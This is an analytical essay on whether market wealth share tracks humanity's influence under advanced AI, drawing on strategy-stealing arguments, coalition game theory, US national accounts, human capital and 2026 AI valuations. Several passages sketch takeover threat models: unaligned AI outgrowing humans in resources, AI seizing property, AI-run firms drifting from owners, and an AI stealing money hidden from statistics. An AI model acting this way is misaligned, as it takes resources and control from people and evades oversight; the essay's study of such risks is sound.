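# Market wealth share as a measure of humanity's influence under advanced AI

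## Why wealth share might measure influence

Wealth share is the market value of everything a group owns, minus its debts, divided by the same total for everyone. Economists use it to compare households or countries. It might also measure whether people keep their influence under advanced AI, meaning their ability to steer what happens, including in the long run, toward what they want. The reasoning starts from a simple case in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), in which humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with what people want, controls the other 1%. Humans might then expect about 99% of the long-run outcome to go their way.

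That expectation needs an argument, because a small share can grow. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an investor who starts with $100 and loses $50 to a rival firm. The rival then triples its money every year, while the investor only doubles what is left. After ten years, the investor holds less than 2% of the combined total. A 99% share today is therefore a guide to the future only if humans can grow their resources about as fast as AI can.

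### The symmetry argument

The reason to think wealth share can measure influence comes from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, a short mathematical post on how much power a group can secure for itself. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total of 1, with no negative shares. The shares may also depend on a fact that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric if it doesn't matter who takes which action, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares.

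Applied to Christiano's case, with 100 equal players of whom 99 are human and one is an AI, the proof runs as follows:

1. The AI picks any policy it likes, including one that chooses actions at random.
2. Each of the 99 human players adopts the same policy and makes its own random choices independently of the others.
3. All 100 players are now in the same position, so by symmetry each has the same expected share.
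4. The shares add up to 1, so each player expects 1%, and the humans together expect 99%.

Taylor's general result is that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected total, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. If the AI side has several members, the majority splits into groups the same size as the AI side, and each group copies the AI side's policy. These groups do not need to coordinate, which matters because a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse.

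The guarantee weakens as the majority shrinks. A coalition with 70% of the players can count on two thirds of the total, but one with 60% can count on only half. A commenter on the post noted that no better general guarantee exists, since in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds cannot get more than half. A coalition with less than half the players has no useful guarantee. Taylor shows this with a game in which every player names a number and those who name the most popular one split the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number always wins, and outsiders rarely guess it. The argument is therefore reassuring if humanity holds nearly everything, but much less so if it holds 40%.

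Taylor also points out that a human group cannot simply repeat an AI's actions, because the best way to gain resources in the real world depends on an agent's circumstances. The group would have to copy the AI's method of turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor leaves open how anyone could do that.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

No rule makes competition for influence symmetric, so Christiano's case rests on a premise he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence has a counterpart that a group of humans with similar resources can use to gain as much.

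The assumption can fail even when the sides have equal resources. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes two ways this can happen. People may be unable to work out what the AI is doing, much as a hedge fund may be unable to see how a secretive rival makes its money. Or they may understand the strategy but be unable to carry it out, like a fund that knows its rival uses machine learning but has no employees who can build such a model.

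In practice, humans would carry out most copied strategies through their own AI systems. The assumption then depends on alignment, meaning whether those systems do what their owners intend. Christiano is not confident that they will. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We could be 12 months away* (November 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system. If the AI systems on the human side do not work for humans, then humans do not control part of the 99% counted as theirs at the start.

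### Christiano's model of capital

Taylor's game has a single round, while Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014) considers how shares change over time. In its basic model, the world's resources at one date produce the resources of the next, and each holder controls what their own resources produce. If every holder reinvested everything, total resources would grow and shares would stay fixed. Holders who spend some of their resources on other things gradually lose share to more patient ones. A patient holder who starts with 1% could still have 1% a very long time later.

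Christiano calls this model naive and says it does not fit the evidence, because the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's world. He attributes most of the mismatch to human labour, because people are the most important resource in the economy and owners of capital cannot control the next generation. He gives four examples of how human labour breaks the model and explains why machine intelligence might fix each problem.

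| Why the model fails today | What machine intelligence might change |
|---|---|
| Each generation has only a weak and unpredictable influence on the values of the next. | Owners could set the values of new machines directly. |
| Most of world output goes to workers as wages, so a holder of 1% of capital receives only about 0.3% of output. | A holder of 1% of resources would also own about 1% of the machine workers, and would collect their earnings. |
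| Governments tax large fortunes, or confiscate and redistribute them. | Machines might gain political representation. Someone whose values 1% of them share would have no particular reason to fear redistribution. |
| Owners die, and the managers who take over have slightly different values. | An owner could build a manager with exactly the same values, and copies of it could serve indefinitely. |

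The change in wages is the most mechanical of the four because it requires only that machines do nearly all the work and owners collect the proceeds. The changes to inherited values and to managers both depend on alignment succeeding. With the political change, redistribution might move wealth from humans to machines if machines gain votes and most of them do not share human values.

Christiano found the overall conclusion plausible but "very far from certain". If it is right, the arrival of machine intelligence would fix the distribution of influence for a long time. He added that much influence might shift during the transition, perhaps to machines with alien values. On this view, the human share of resources in the years around the transition matters far more than any group's share has before, which is the main reason to measure it.

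### From resources to market wealth

Christiano writes about resources and "flexible influence", influence that people can put to whatever use they later choose, not about market value. But resources have no common physical unit. A country may hold farmland, power stations, data centres and companies, and market prices value them all in one currency. Because owners can sell one asset and buy another, a price also gives a rough idea of what else the owner could have had instead. Money is also flexible in something close to Christiano's sense, since people can hold it without deciding what it is for.

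With market wealth standing in for resources, the human wealth share is:

W_H / (W_H + W_A)

Here W_H is the wealth of humans and W_A is the wealth of AI systems, both after debts. If humans own $99 for every $1 that AI systems own, the human share is 99%. Stocks in AI companies count toward W_H as long as people own them, so a boom in AI stocks does not by itself reduce the human share.

W_A is harder to define. Official accounts don't list AIs as owners, so a strictly legal count puts W_A at zero and the human share at 100%. Those figures would stay the same whatever AI systems did, unless the law changed. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to hold property, make contracts and bring claims for damages, as corporations can. They argue that under present law humans and AIs each have reason to disempower the other, and that trade would give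 both sides something to lose.

Alternatively, W_A could include assets that AI systems direct in practice while people hold the legal title. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations that AI systems would run and humans would own. Successful ones would accumulate resources, and AIs might come to control a large part of the economy. If these corporations held a fifth of all wealth, the human share would be 100% by legal title but 80% by control. Counting by control is probably closer to what Christiano had in mind, since in his 2014 model values "control" a resource only if it is actually serving them. But it requires judging who really controls each asset, and much of the appeal of market wealth is that it seems to avoid such judgements.

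Other measures assess influence directly, without using wealth. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. This is close to flexible influence, though no statistical office publishes figures for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) stresses sources of influence that a balance sheet omits. People vote, choose what to buy and supply labour, and institutions have served human interests partly because they could not function without human participation. Once AI replaces that participation, people could lose influence even if what they own does not change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the end point, in which humans remain numerous and "materially prosperous" but have permanently lost any meaningful say over the direction of civilisation.

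### Four links between wealth and influence

For wealth share to track influence, four things have to be true of the wealth in question.

1. **Prices reflect command over resources.** The market value of an asset has to correspond to something its owner could use or obtain. The US national balance sheet, the valuations of AI companies in 2026 and the changing price of British land all test this link.
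2. **Owners can turn the wealth into control.** Control is the power to decide how a particular asset or organisation is used. Japan's asset bubble tests whether owners can spend paper wealth, which exists only as a current market valuation. The ownership arrangements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta test whether owning part of a company brings a matching say in it, and the 2026 US midterms test what money can obtain in politics.
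3. **Law and force uphold the claim.** Russia's frozen reserves and the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia are cases in which states overrode an owner.
4. **The owner, and not someone else, directs the asset.** Index funds and AI agents both separate the person who owns from the party that decides.

If any link between wealth and influence fails, wealth share no longer measures influence accurately. It can overstate or understate influence, because when one owner has less control than their wealth suggests, someone else usually has more.

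A sufficiently powerful AI system might simply take the property it wants. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi argues that giving AIs property rights would reduce this danger, because AIs that own property would be more reluctant to undermine the security of property in general, including human property. If Assadi is right, a positive W_A could make W_H safer, and human influence might be more secure with a somewhat lower human share. The argument assumes that AIs would continue to need the same legal system that protects people. It is related to the broader claim that capital owners will keep their share under advanced AI, which the history of British landowners helps to test.

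*How to Count AIs* suggests that human ownership limits how far an AI-run company could drift from its owner's goals, because the owner would not willingly let the AI use the company's assets for its own private goals. This limit holds only if the owner notices what is happening and can still intervene.

### Unequal saving

Even if all four links hold, equal amounts of wealth may bring unequal long-run influence, because owners want different things from it. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI owns 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on shaping the future. Humans own the other 99% but spend only a tenth of it, or 9.9% of the world's resources, on the future. The AI therefore accounts for 1/10.9 of the spending on the future, which gives it about 9% of long-run influence, or nine times its share of wealth.

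The effect grows as the AI's share of wealth rises. With the same tenfold difference in saving, humans and AI have equal long-run influence when humans still own about 91% of all wealth. If the human share falls below that, even to 90%, AI has more long-run influence than humans, and Taylor's theorem no longer gives humans a floor.

Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI. Once humans have set aside their tenth, that part can grow as fast as the AI's resources, so the ratio stays constant. The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that a single loss could still eliminate much of the future's potential value, and that people might decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term from the beginning.

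The loss also recurs if humans make the division repeatedly. Suppose both sides earn 5% a year, the AI reinvests all of its return, and humans reinvest a tenth of theirs and consume the rest. The human share then falls from 99% to about 55% within a century. Wealth statistics would show this decline as it happened, whereas in Christiano's original example they would not show the difference until humans had spent the money.

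### The unit-sum objection

Wei Dai's more basic objection is that the symmetry argument requires a unit-sum game, and the world is not one. The last step of Taylor's proof uses the fixed total to infer the majority's share from the minority's. That step fails if players can destroy part of the total or threaten to.

Wei Dai illustrates this with a game between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win. A values its own victory at 3, a victory for B at 2 and a loss for both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A the win with 60% probability and otherwise makes both players lose. If A passes, B gets the same options, but B's button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each wins with 50% probability.

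The game can be solved by working backwards from B's turn. B would expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing, so it would press. A can foresee this, so it expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, compared with 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without either player pressing the button. Both players had the same moves, but A gave way because it had more to lose from mutual ruin. It could not copy B's indifference to ruin without ceasing to care about the things it values. If A and B had each held half of the world's wealth, their wealth shares would not have predicted this result.

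Waste alone does not have this effect. In another of Wei Dai's models, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning resources from the first. Each burns half of what it has and ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy, instead of the 1 it would have had under peaceful division, but each still has half of what remains. Wealth share becomes a misleading measure of influence when one side is more willing than the other to risk destruction, and people who want to protect human lives may well be the more cautious side.

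People disagree about how often such situations would arise. One answer to Wei Dai is that if people solve alignment almost completely, the contest over the far future is mostly about dividing a fixed stock of distant resources, so it is close to unit-sum. Wei Dai replies that large wars, or even the possibility of them, are enough to stop it from being unit-sum.

Christiano accepts that the strategy-stealing assumption is not strictly true, and his 2019 essay lists eleven ways it might fail, most of them unrelated to the unit-sum condition. He still considers it a good enough approximation to be useful, and treats the failures as problems for people to work on one at a time. His judgment is about resources, however, and using market wealth in their place adds a second approximation.

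## The US national balance sheet: how wealth is counted and what it leaves out

The wealth-share formula requires a total for what everyone owns. Official statisticians calculate this with a national balance sheet, which records what each sector of a country owns and owes at a given date. The Federal Reserve's quarterly *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) put the country's net wealth at $166.7 trillion at the end of March 2026.

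### Sectors, assets and liabilities

The Federal Reserve divides the economy into households (together with nonprofit organisations), businesses, financial institutions, the federal government, state and local governments, and the rest of the world. A mortgage is an asset for the bank and a liability for the household that owes it, so the two entries cancel when statisticians add the sectors' balance sheets together. The Federal Reserve therefore leaves financial claims within the country out of national wealth. It counts buildings, equipment and other nonfinancial assets, then adjusts for the financial claims Americans and foreigners hold on each other.

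| Part of US net wealth, end of March 2026 | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Homes, durable goods and other nonfinancial assets of households and nonprofits | 62.9 |
| Nonfinancial assets of unincorporated businesses | 19.8 |
| Nonfinancial assets of corporations | 86.3 |
| Nonfinancial assets of the federal government | 5.0 |
| Nonfinancial assets of state and local governments | 17.6 |
| Net claims on the rest of the world | −25.0 |
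| Total (parts may not sum because of rounding) | 166.7 |

The Federal Reserve calculates the $86.3 trillion for corporations from the market value of their equity, not by counting factories and computers. It adds what corporations owe, subtracts their financial assets, and treats the remainder as the value of everything else they have. When share prices rise, the measured stock of corporate assets rises too, even if nobody has built anything. In the first quarter of 2026, share prices fell, and this line of the balance sheet fell by $3.3 trillion.

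Households and nonprofits had a net worth of $183.0 trillion on the same date, about $16 trillion more than the wealth of the whole country. The gap is roughly the amount by which government debts exceed the government assets in the accounts, which leave out public land. American governments therefore have a negative share of the wealth counted, even though they tax, legislate and command the armed forces. Wealth share does not measure their influence directly, and the balance sheet omits their power to tax.

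### Tracing shares to their final owners

Companies own a large part of the nation's assets, but people and other institutions own the companies. An index fund might own a share in an AI developer, a retirement plan might own part of the fund, and a nurse might have savings in the plan. Each intermediary has a liability to the next owner that matches its asset, so the balance sheet counts the value only once, as the nurse's wealth.

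The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) lists $217.8 trillion in assets and $21.9 trillion in debts for US households and nonprofits at the end of June 2026. Their net worth was $195.9 trillion, up $12.8 trillion that spring. Corporate shares were the largest asset, at $74.0 trillion, ahead of owner-occupied homes at $49.8 trillion. The figure for shares includes shares people hold through mutual funds, some pension plans and some life insurance.

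The Federal Reserve estimates most of these holdings indirectly. For many assets, including shares and deposits, it starts from a known total, subtracts what the other sectors hold, and assigns the remainder to households. The household sector has therefore included owners not ordinarily considered households, such as private equity funds and personal trusts. Foreign owners have their own sector, which held $19.4 trillion of US corporate shares at the end of March.

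### Why the human share is always 100%

This method sets the human share at 100% regardless of the data. AI systems cannot legally own property, so every asset ultimately belongs to a household, a nonprofit, a government or a foreign owner, and the foreign owners are the households, nonprofits and governments of other countries. The international rules have no other category of final owner. *Estimation of Global Wealth Aggregates in WID.world* (Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues, 2026) lists the six basic sectors as households, nonprofits, nonfinancial corporations, financial corporations, government and the rest of the world.

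The 100% figure might stay the same even if an AI system stole money. If the system moved the money into an account that no regulator could identify, the Federal Reserve would probably attribute the balance to households, because it calculates their holdings by subtraction and no other sector would report the money.

Statisticians can add sectors when they have the information. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve separated hedge funds from households, using data from regulatory filings listed in its *Release Highlights*. A sector for assets under AI direction would similarly need a definition of what it means for an AI to direct an asset and a rule requiring somebody to report it.

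### Market value and book value

Even with the owners settled, there are two ways to value what companies have. Bauluz and colleagues use both, following the economists Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman. Market-value national wealth is the wealth of the private sector (households and nonprofits) plus that of the government, with companies valued at the price of their shares. Book-value national wealth values companies at their recorded assets minus their debts. The relation between them is:

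book-value wealth = market-value wealth + residual corporate wealth

Residual corporate wealth is the book value of companies minus the market value of their shares. It is negative when investors value companies at more than their recorded net assets. The ratio of market value to book value is Tobin's Q.

The table shows a small, hypothetical closed economy with one AI firm. The firm has data centres worth 25 and has borrowed 5 from households, so its book value is 20. Investors expect large profits and value its shares at 50. Minus signs mark liabilities, and the firm's shares count as a liability to its shareholders.

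| | Households | Government | AI firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 60 | | | 60 |
| Roads | | 20 | | 20 |
| Data centres | | | 25 | 25 |
| Shares in the AI firm | 50 | | −50 | 0 |
| The AI firm's bonds | 5 | | −5 | 0 |
| Government bonds | 10 | −10 | | 0 |
| Net wealth | 125 | 10 | −30 | 105 |

Market-value national wealth is 125 + 10 = 135. Book-value national wealth is 105, which is also the total value of the houses, roads and data centres. The two differ by 30 because the firm's shares are worth 50 and its book value is 20, which gives a Tobin's Q of 50/20 = 2.5. The Federal Reserve's method gives 135, because the Federal Reserve would infer from the share price that the firm has assets of 55, not the 25 on its books.

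The source of the extra 30 matters for influence. Bauluz and colleagues give two main explanations for a Q above 1. The firm may own assets that its accounts undervalue, such as the results of its research, or it may have market power, which raises its value without adding to its assets. If the 30 comes from a trained model, the shareholders own a productive resource missing from the accounts. Market power would instead entitle them to the extra money customers can be overcharged, without adding to the resources the country can use.

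Bauluz and colleagues also explain that Q can be below 1 when shareholders lack full control of a company's assets because they have to share power with workers and other stakeholders. By this reasoning, a share price partly measures control. If AI weakened the bargaining position of a firm's workers by making them easy to replace, the firm's shares could rise simply because power had moved from workers to shareholders.

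If humans own all the wealth, their share is 100% under either valuation. But the choice of valuation changes the shares when assets are counted by who directs them. Suppose an AI system runs the firm in the example. It directs 24% of national wealth at book value (25 of 105) and 41% at market value (55 of 135).

### Data and AI software in the 2025 standard

Part of the gap between market and book value comes from rules about what counts as an asset. Most countries follow the System of National Accounts, an international standard last given a major revision in 2008. The United Nations resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) recommends that member states adopt a new edition.

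The main change for AI companies is that the 2025 edition counts information as a produced asset if it is digital and brings an economic benefit when used in production. The 2008 edition counted a database but not the information inside it (Singh 2025). According to Strassner, in *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, the new edition also lists AI as an "of which" item under computer software, so that countries can separate AI programs from others where that is useful. The new standard therefore treats AI as something people own and does not include it among the owners.

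These changes will probably narrow the gap but not close it. Firms produce most data for their own use, so it has no sale price to record. The IMF's *Identifying, Valuing, and Reporting Government Data* notes that the draft standard values such data at the sum of its production costs, and uses market value only for data that is for sale. A firm that spends 10 on a data set from which it expects to earn 100 would record an asset of 10. Investors who know about the data set might add closer to 100 to the firm's value.

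The new rules should affect book-value wealth more than market-value wealth. The Federal Reserve derives the figure for corporate assets in the US accounts from share prices, so it already includes whatever investors think a company's data and models are worth. Whether market value is a better or worse guide to AI assets than book value therefore depends on how well investors judge those assets.

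### Price effects and volume effects

National wealth can grow because people save and build new things, which is a volume effect, or because existing assets become more expensive, which is a price effect. Economists separate the two with this equation:

W(t+1) = (W(t) + S(t)) × (1 + q(t))

Here W(t) is wealth at the start of the year, S(t) is saving during the year, and q(t) is the real capital gain, meaning the rise in asset prices beyond general inflation. If a country starts with 100, saves 2 and has a real capital gain of 5%, it ends the year with 102 × 1.05 = 107.1. Saving accounts for 2 of the 7.1 increase, and higher asset prices account for the other 5.1.

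US households and nonprofits began 2025 with $169.8 trillion in wealth and ended it with $182.9 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve. They saved about $1.05 trillion and added about $0.40 trillion to their stock of cars, appliances and other durable goods, so S was about $1.45 trillion, or only about 11% of the increase in wealth. The equation then gives a capital gain of 6.8%, some of which is ordinary inflation because the figures are in current dollars.

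That calculation somewhat understates the volume effect. When a company builds a data centre with its retained profits, its shares should become more valuable, and the household account shows a capital gain even though the gain comes from saving and investment. But nonfinancial corporations saved only $3.2 trillion in 2025, before allowing for depreciation. Even if all of that were counted as volume, prices would still account for almost two thirds of the growth in household wealth. The pattern seems to extend beyond the United States. McKinsey's *Balancing the global books* puts global wealth at a record $600 trillion at the start of 2025 and attributes much of the growth to rising asset prices.

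Changes in asset prices are harder to interpret as changes in influence. *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty's 2013 book, used the market value of tradable assets to measure both wealth and productive capital. *Capital and Wealth in the Twenty-First Century* (2015), a critique of the book, objects that this counts some capital gains as new capital when only the discount rate, the annual return that investors require, has changed. If that rate falls from 5% to 4%, an asset that pays $5 a year forever rises in value from $100 to $125, but its owner still receives $5 a year.

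If all asset prices rise by the same proportion, every group's wealth share stays the same, apart from the effect of debts. Shares change when some assets gain more value than others, which increases the shares of the groups that own those assets.

### How wealth is divided among people

A human share of 100% says nothing about which humans have the wealth. Distributional accounts fill this gap by dividing the national totals among groups of households. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes three steps:

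1. Statisticians match the definitions in the national accounts to those in the Survey of Consumer Finances, which asks a representative sample of households about their assets and debts every three years.
2. They estimate each group's balance sheet for the quarters between surveys, and forecast it for the quarters after the latest one.
3. They calculate each group's share of every type of asset and debt, and apply those shares to the national totals.

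Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports the results for the second quarter of 2026.

| Group of US households | Share of household wealth |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% |
| Bottom half | 2.3% |

The top 1%'s share was the highest since the series began in 1989, and the richest 0.1% alone had 15% of wealth. The bottom half's share was 3.5% in 1989, peaked at 4.1% in 1992, and fell below 1% after the housing crash. The latest figures are partly forecasts and may change, since the Federal Reserve (2026) released the results of its 2025 survey only in October.

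Stock ownership explains much of the recent movement. The top 1% own about 51% of corporate shares and mutual funds, while the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the bottom half's share at 1.1%. If these assets gain $1 trillion, about $510 billion goes to the top 1% and about $11 billion to the bottom half. Because the bottom half has fifty times as many households, the average gain per household is more than 2,000 times as large in the top 1%.

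Humanity's share can therefore stay fixed while most people's share falls. Suppose AI triples the value of what the richest 1% of American households own and leaves everyone else's wealth unchanged. The top 1%'s share would rise from 32.5% to 59% and the other 99%'s share would fall from 67.5% to 41%, even though humans would still own everything.

This also complicates the symmetry argument for using wealth share. Taylor's game had 99 human players of equal weight. If US households took part in proportion to their wealth, the richest 1% would supply about a third of the human players and the bottom half about one in 43. Humans as a group might keep nearly all the influence while most people had very little.

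For the rest of the world, the main source is the World Inequality Database, for which Bauluz and colleagues estimate the national totals. They cover 216 countries from 1980 to 2025, and use a regression model to fill many of the gaps where a country has no full balance sheet. A wealth share for all of humanity would therefore be based partly on modelled figures. The sources also define wealth differently. Bauluz and colleagues regard unfunded pensions as promises with no wealth behind them and remove them from the US figures, whereas the Federal Reserve counts $16.7 trillion of defined benefit pension entitlements as household assets. Such choices tend to affect the measured share of the middle groups most, since pensions are a large part of their wealth. Some estimates of concentration are higher than the Federal Reserve's. McKinsey, for example, estimates that the top 1% held 35% of US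 wealth in 2024, and at least 20% in every major economy it covers.

### Human capital

For most people, the ability to earn a living is worth more than anything they own. Economists call the present value of people's future earnings from work their human capital. A worker who expects to earn $50,000 a year for another 30 years has human capital of about $865,000 at a 4% annual discount rate. The Federal Reserve's accounts and the System of National Accounts both leave out human capital because nobody can sell their future working life on a market.

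The World Bank includes human capital in its measure of national wealth. To judge whether a country's development is sustainable, *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) adds human capital to produced capital such as roads and factories, natural capital such as forests and fossil fuels, and net foreign assets. The 2024 edition carries the series to 2020. In the previous edition, *Global and Regional Trends in Wealth, 1995–2018* (Lange, Herrera and Naikal, 2021) estimated global wealth at $1,152 trillion in 2018. Human capital made up 64% of it, or about $102,000 of the $160,000 per person. That share had barely changed from 62% in 1995. In low-income countries it was only 50%.

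Leaving out human capital, almost two thirds of the total, might not matter much if it grew at the same rate as other wealth, but advanced AI could change that. For example, in an economy with 60 units of human capital and 40 of other assets, automation might cut the value of people's future earnings by nine tenths, from 60 to 6.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Other assets | 40 | 40 |
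| Human capital | 60 | 6 |
| Wealth in the standard accounts | 40 | 40 |
| Wealth including human capital | 100 | 46 |
| Human capital as a share of the total | 60% | 13% |

The standard accounts show no change in total wealth, but with human capital included, the total falls by more than half. Leaving out human capital also distorts measures of who directs how much wealth. If AI systems direct half of the other assets, their share stays at 50% in the standard accounts but rises from 20% to 43% when human capital is included.

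In practice, other assets would probably rise above 40, because the machines that replaced the workers would earn money for their owners. In the extreme case, company shares gain the full 54 lost in human capital, so other assets rise to 94 and wealth including human capital stays at 100. National wealth as measured in the standard accounts would more than double. Those accounts include a machine that does a job, through the share price of the company that owns it, but not the person who did the job before. Replacing people with machines can therefore look like it creates wealth when it partly transfers wealth from workers to shareholders.

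That transfer would make wealth more concentrated, though standard distributional accounts might not show it. Suppose the richest 1% own 32.5% of other assets and 10% of human capital. Their share of wealth including human capital would be 19% before automation and, in the extreme case, 31% afterwards. The standard accounts would put their share at 32.5% both before and after.

Estimates based on current wages can also lag behind changes in expected earnings. If the worker on $50,000 learns that automation will end the job in ten years, with no other work to follow, the present value of their earnings falls immediately from $865,000 to about $406,000, but the estimate would not show the loss until the wages stopped.

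Human capital is also an imperfect measure of influence. It is less flexible than money because people cannot sell it or pool it to buy a company. But workers can withhold their labour, and *Gradual Disempowerment* stresses this as one of their sources of influence. A fall in human capital is a rough sign that this source is shrinking, which market wealth figures do not show.

Governments might replace lost wages with public payments. The 2015 critique of Piketty describes "transfer wealth", the value of future government benefits, as another large form of wealth that market values leave out. The Federal Reserve likewise excludes Social Security, the US public pension system, from its count of pension entitlements. If most people came to live on such payments, legislatures could change their main claim on the world's resources, and their measured wealth would not include it.

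## AI company valuations in 2026

*AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that American households' wealth grew by $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, their largest quarterly gain in dollars. Shares accounted for $10.7 trillion of the increase and real estate for $1.1 trillion, according to Federal Reserve figures. Krishna Guha, an economist at the investment bank Evercore ISI, attributes the gain to the AI boom and the earnings that investors expect from it.

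A matching change in anyone's influence is hard to find. The country did not acquire $10.7 trillion worth of new factories, data centres or software in three months. If the richest 1% of households received 51% of the gain on shares, in line with their holdings, their share of household wealth rose by only about one percentage point, from 31.4% to 32.5%.

People could also buy more than before, but not $10.7 trillion more. Peck and Phillips cite Federal Reserve research finding that each extra dollar of stock market wealth raises spending by about one cent. At that rate, the gain would add about $107 billion to spending. The rest stays in people's accounts, where its value depends on share prices. US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows by 19 November, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). This put them below their end-of-June level, so at least part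 of the record gain had disappeared.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first major AI lab to go public when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives an offer price of $83 a share and a first-day close of $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported a close of $119.68.

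OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. It sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its latest funding round but settled for $1.25 trillion, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the company had raised $15 billion at that valuation by 12 November. The Express Tribune expects a public listing in 2027 (*OpenAI eyes $1.2 trillion funding round*, 2026).

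| Company | Status | Latest valuation | Earlier in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (AI chips) | Listed | $3.6 trillion (19 November) | Over $1 trillion higher in October |
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November | About $2.2 trillion (3 December) | $965 billion |
| OpenAI | Private | $1.25 trillion (November) | $852 billion |

According to press reports, AI-related companies make up about half of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies weighted by market value. Scott (2026), in *With AI Stocks Representing Half The S&P 500*, puts the share at "nearly 50%" but does not define "AI-related" or say who calculated the figure. Analysts at the bank JPMorgan gave a more traceable estimate, listing 30 AI-linked companies that they said made up about 44% of the index in late 2025.

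Any list of AI companies depends on judgement, because companies like Microsoft and Amazon sell AI but earn much of their money from other things. Apple is worth $5.1 trillion, so including it changes the total more than including Nvidia does. The index also leaves out OpenAI, which is private, and did not yet include Anthropic on the day Anthropic went public.

The Bank of England and the IMF were warning about share prices before the 2026 gains. In October 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee singled out technology companies focused on AI, and noted that five companies made up almost 30% of the S&P 500, the highest concentration in 50 years. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2025 found that the prices of risky assets were well above the levels implied by its valuation models. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank judged that US share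 valuations were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble, which burst in 2000. US households' holdings of shares then grew from $64.5 trillion at the end of 2025 to $74.0 trillion in June 2026.

Even if these warnings are right, they are about investors' returns, not how powerful AI will become. Scott recalls that the Nasdaq Composite fell by nearly 80% after the dot-com bubble, while the internet went on to change almost every industry. Anyone who judged the internet's importance by share prices at the bottom of that fall would have badly underestimated it.

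### How a few sales value a whole company

A company's valuation is the last price paid for a share, multiplied by the total number of shares. ABC News's figures imply that Anthropic has about 18.0 billion shares. It sold 1.127 billion, or about 6%, to the public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Trading in a small part of the company therefore sets the value of all of it, including the shares of founders, employees and early investors who sold nothing.

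The table applies each price to the same 18.0 billion shares.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Implied valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| About 24 November | About $82 | $1.48 trillion |
| 1 December | Above $110 | Above $1.98 trillion |
| Close reported on 3 December | $119.68 | $2.16 trillion |

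Anthropic's valuation rose by about $500 billion, or a third, in the week to 1 December. The company joined a large-cap share index around that time, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, so some of the rise may have come from those purchases rather than from anyone's view of the company. Anthropic's ability to shape the world seems very unlikely to have grown by a third in the same week.

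The number of shares used in a valuation is also partly a choice. Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) put the company's value at up to $1.02 trillion on those terms, while ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) gave $1.4 trillion. At $78 a share, the lower figure implies about 13 billion shares and the higher one about 18 billion. The difference probably comes from how they count shares that have not been issued yet. A "fully diluted" valuation, such as the $1.8 trillion in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World's 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026), includes the shares people would receive if they exercised their options or converted other securities.

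Private valuations are also problematic because new investors usually buy preferred shares, which have protections that ordinary shares lack. Suppose an investor pays $20 million for 20 million of a firm's 100 million shares, giving the firm a headline valuation of $100 million. The firm is equally likely to turn out to be worth $150 million or $10 million. If things go badly, the investor is repaid first, up to the $20 million invested.

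- **If the firm succeeds,** the investor's 20% is worth $30 million and the other shares are worth $120 million.
- **If the firm fails,** the investor takes the whole $10 million and the other shareholders get nothing.

The investor receives $20 million on average, so the price is fair. But the firm is worth only $80 million on average, and the ordinary shares are worth 75 cents each, not the $1 used in the headline valuation.

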